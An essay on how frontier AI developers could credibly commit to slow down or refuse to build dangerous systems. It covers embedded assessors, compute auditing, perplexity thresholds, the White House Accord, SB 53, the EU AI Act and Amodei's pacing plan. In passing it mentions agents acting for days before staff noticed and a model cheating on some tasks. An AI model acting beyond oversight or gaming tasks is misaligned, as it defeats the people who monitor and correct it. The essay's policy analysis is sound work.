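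A refusal can also inform other people. If a company scrapped a nearly finished product worth billions, rivals, investors and governments would have a strong reason to think that something was wrong with the product. A signed letter about the dangers of AI is weaker evidence, because anyone can sign one with little sacrifice. Rivals using similar methods would have the most to learn from the refusal, but they would learn much less if the company kept its reasons secret or if they could attribute its decision to a lack of money.

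Amodei's answer to the objection is the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because staff and customers come to expect them elsewhere. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Embedded assessors are a recent example in favour of his argument. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, without waiting for other companies, and by mid-November OpenAI had agreements with four organisations. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident and had other reasons to want outside scrutiny. Letting in assessors is also a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a system, so rivals might copy the first and not the second. The Race to the Top also gives a company a reason to stay near the lead, which it could use to justify never refusing to build a system.

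A company can avoid falling behind by promising to refuse only if its rivals do. In the example where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, a company that refuses alone ends up at −50. A company that made a conditional promise and could see its rival building would build too, and end up at −25. The conditional promise is therefore safer for the company, but if the rival goes ahead it is worse for everybody else, because the chance of catastrophe is 30% instead of 25%.

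OpenAI leans towards such promises. Its November post calls the refusal "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", and Constantin reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such promises can still fail if every company waits for another to act first. Someone has to propose the limit, and the others have to be able to check that it has been kept.

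### What embedded assessors can check

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls embedded assessors the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

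Assessors checking a refusal have to establish that the company is not doing something, which is harder than testing a finished model. The best evidence is probably the record of what the company's computers are doing, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. Suppose a company's chips run for 100 million hours in a month, and the assessors can match 97 million of those hours to work they have examined. The remaining 3 million hours would be too few for a forbidden training run that needed 20 million, but enough for one that needed two million, and the number of hours a run needs falls as training methods become more efficient. The assessors would also have to know about all the company's computers, including any it rents.

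Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, AI assessors work by agreement with the company they are assessing and cannot make it stop. A company might also choose the assessor likely to be most lenient. To prevent such "evaluator shopping", Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 call for somebody to rate the assessors and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

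The largest gap is that assessors can't reassure Anthropic or OpenAI about a developer that admits no assessors. Assessors at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, and METR works at both companies, so it could tell each whether the other was keeping to a shared limit if their confidentiality rules allowed it.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Companies that agreed to stop at the same point would need a common way of telling when they had reached it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

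perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

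OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

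Limits based on perplexity have one clear advantage over the obvious alternative, a cap on the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so models could grow steadily more capable under such a cap. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

Perplexity is still a poor measure of danger. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that write out long reasoning before answering, which does not lower their perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-5.2 as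 about as capable as GPT-4, and a company at the limit could have kept improving its models in other ways.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One company's software treats the word as a single token, so its model has a perplexity of 16. The other splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its model has a perplexity of 4, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but the companies would also need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI can't realistically give its rivals its own source code for this purpose.

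Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would not show which abilities a model had or whether it behaved well. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Two models could also predict text equally well while one cheated in 1% of tasks and the other in half. Perplexity is more useful for deciding when a model has improved enough to need new tests than for separating safe systems from dangerous ones.

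Pachocki accepts that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the race model, this knowledge makes disaster more likely, because a company that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let them escape the race to the bottom. Publishing capability scores without an agreed limit therefore risks making companies hurry without helping them coordinate.

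### The White House Accord

The developers' most prominent joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it asks for:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
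2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These checks on how a company monitors its models would have been valuable at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when staff did not realise for days what their agents were doing. But they set no level of capability or risk at which a company must stop.

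The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed it.

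In the two-company example, outside auditors could raise each company's confidence that the other is keeping its word, so the accord might help if both already wanted to refuse. It would not help if each company did better by building, whatever the other did. A review of a rival also gives a developer little reassurance if the developer does not know what the reviewers require. The federal government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, set up under an executive order of 2 June, but it had kept the rules confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Trump to publish them.

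### Laws in force

A law can change the payoffs as well as the companies' beliefs about each other. In the example where each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, building is always the better choice without a law. A penalty of more than 10 for building would make refusing better if the rival also refused, and a penalty of more than 30 would make refusing better whatever the rival did. The law would also remove a legal obstacle to joint restraint, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with their competitors. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

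California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mainly about disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to test their frontier models, publish summaries of the results, and publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the law as signed limits the fine to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public. A company that expected to win the race would not change its plans to avoid such a fine, though it might to avoid the publicity.

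The European Union's rules come closer to a refusal commitment. Developers can use a code of practice published in 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, and they must assess loss of control as one of those risks. As in the Seoul commitments, each company decides what it will accept. But the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Withdrawal would not stop a company from training the model and using it elsewhere.

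These powers depend on the Commission finding out what has happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the uncertainty may be part of the reason.

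### Proposals to control the pace

Anthropic has asked for stronger laws in stages. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including his company, had long concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because little else seemed achievable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, including loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay goes further, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) details. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when training or internal use began, not just before release. A government agency could stop both the training and the release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities, which Parekh calls close to a licence to train. Federal law would set a minimum, and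 states could go beyond it in most areas.

Under the same plan, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, which it attributes to pressure from investors and the race. One would expect this difference in the assurance game, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too.

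The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as wholly inadequate in his response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, whereas six of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A developer might also try to avoid the rule by releasing many improvements, each too small to trigger a wait.

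Any such law needs institutions that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that OpenAI made in June for giving much more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure capability, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Amodei's agency would face the same gaps. It would have to decide when safeguards were adequate, but the companies it regulated would know the most about this. Even after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, a federal law would also need the signature of a president who has said that AI companies should police themselves.

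In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A G20 agreement could reach China as well as the United States, which neither California nor the American companies can do alone. Its effect would depend on whether countries agreed to limit what developers may build, and the announced aims do not include such a limit.

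| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When a developer must stop | Penalty for a developer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies | No stated point | None |
| California's SB 53 | Law | When its own framework requires it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | When it judges the risks unacceptable | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
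| Amodei's proposal | Outline for legislation | When an agency finds safeguards inadequate; for 60–90 days before using a new model to build the next | The agency could block training or release |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | No stated point | None stated |
| Ban on superintelligence | Demand in an open letter | Before building it, until scientists and the public support going ahead | None stated |

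### Who should set the pace

The political scientist David Karpf objects to companies setting the pace of AI at all. Even a well-designed agreement between developers would not answer this objection, because executives who agree to slow down are still deciding for everyone how much risk to take, and they can agree to speed up again. Amodei's plan partly answers it, because Congress and an agency would make the decisions, even if a company wrote the first draft. OpenAI's plan leaves it largely unanswered, because Altman and Brockman want society to choose the limits but, as Parekh notes, give governments no role in enforcing them. The objection applies much less to a developer's refusal to build than to its decision to go ahead, since refusing imposes no new danger on people who had no say.

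Others think any pace is too fast. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes driving more slowly, but Häggström says a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop the car. The call for a ban on superintelligence rests on similar reasoning. A ban that every country enforced would remove companies' fear of losing to a rival, which is their strongest reason to break their promises.

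Amodei considers a halt both undesirable and infeasible, because authoritarian states might build the system first. That danger is real if only one side stops, but it is an argument only against a ban that nobody can verify. His own plan faces the same verification problem, because it ends with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Embedded assessors might let two American companies trust each other. Nobody has arranged anything similar between the United States and China, whose governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other that it had lost control of a system, but neither could use it to check whether the other was building one.
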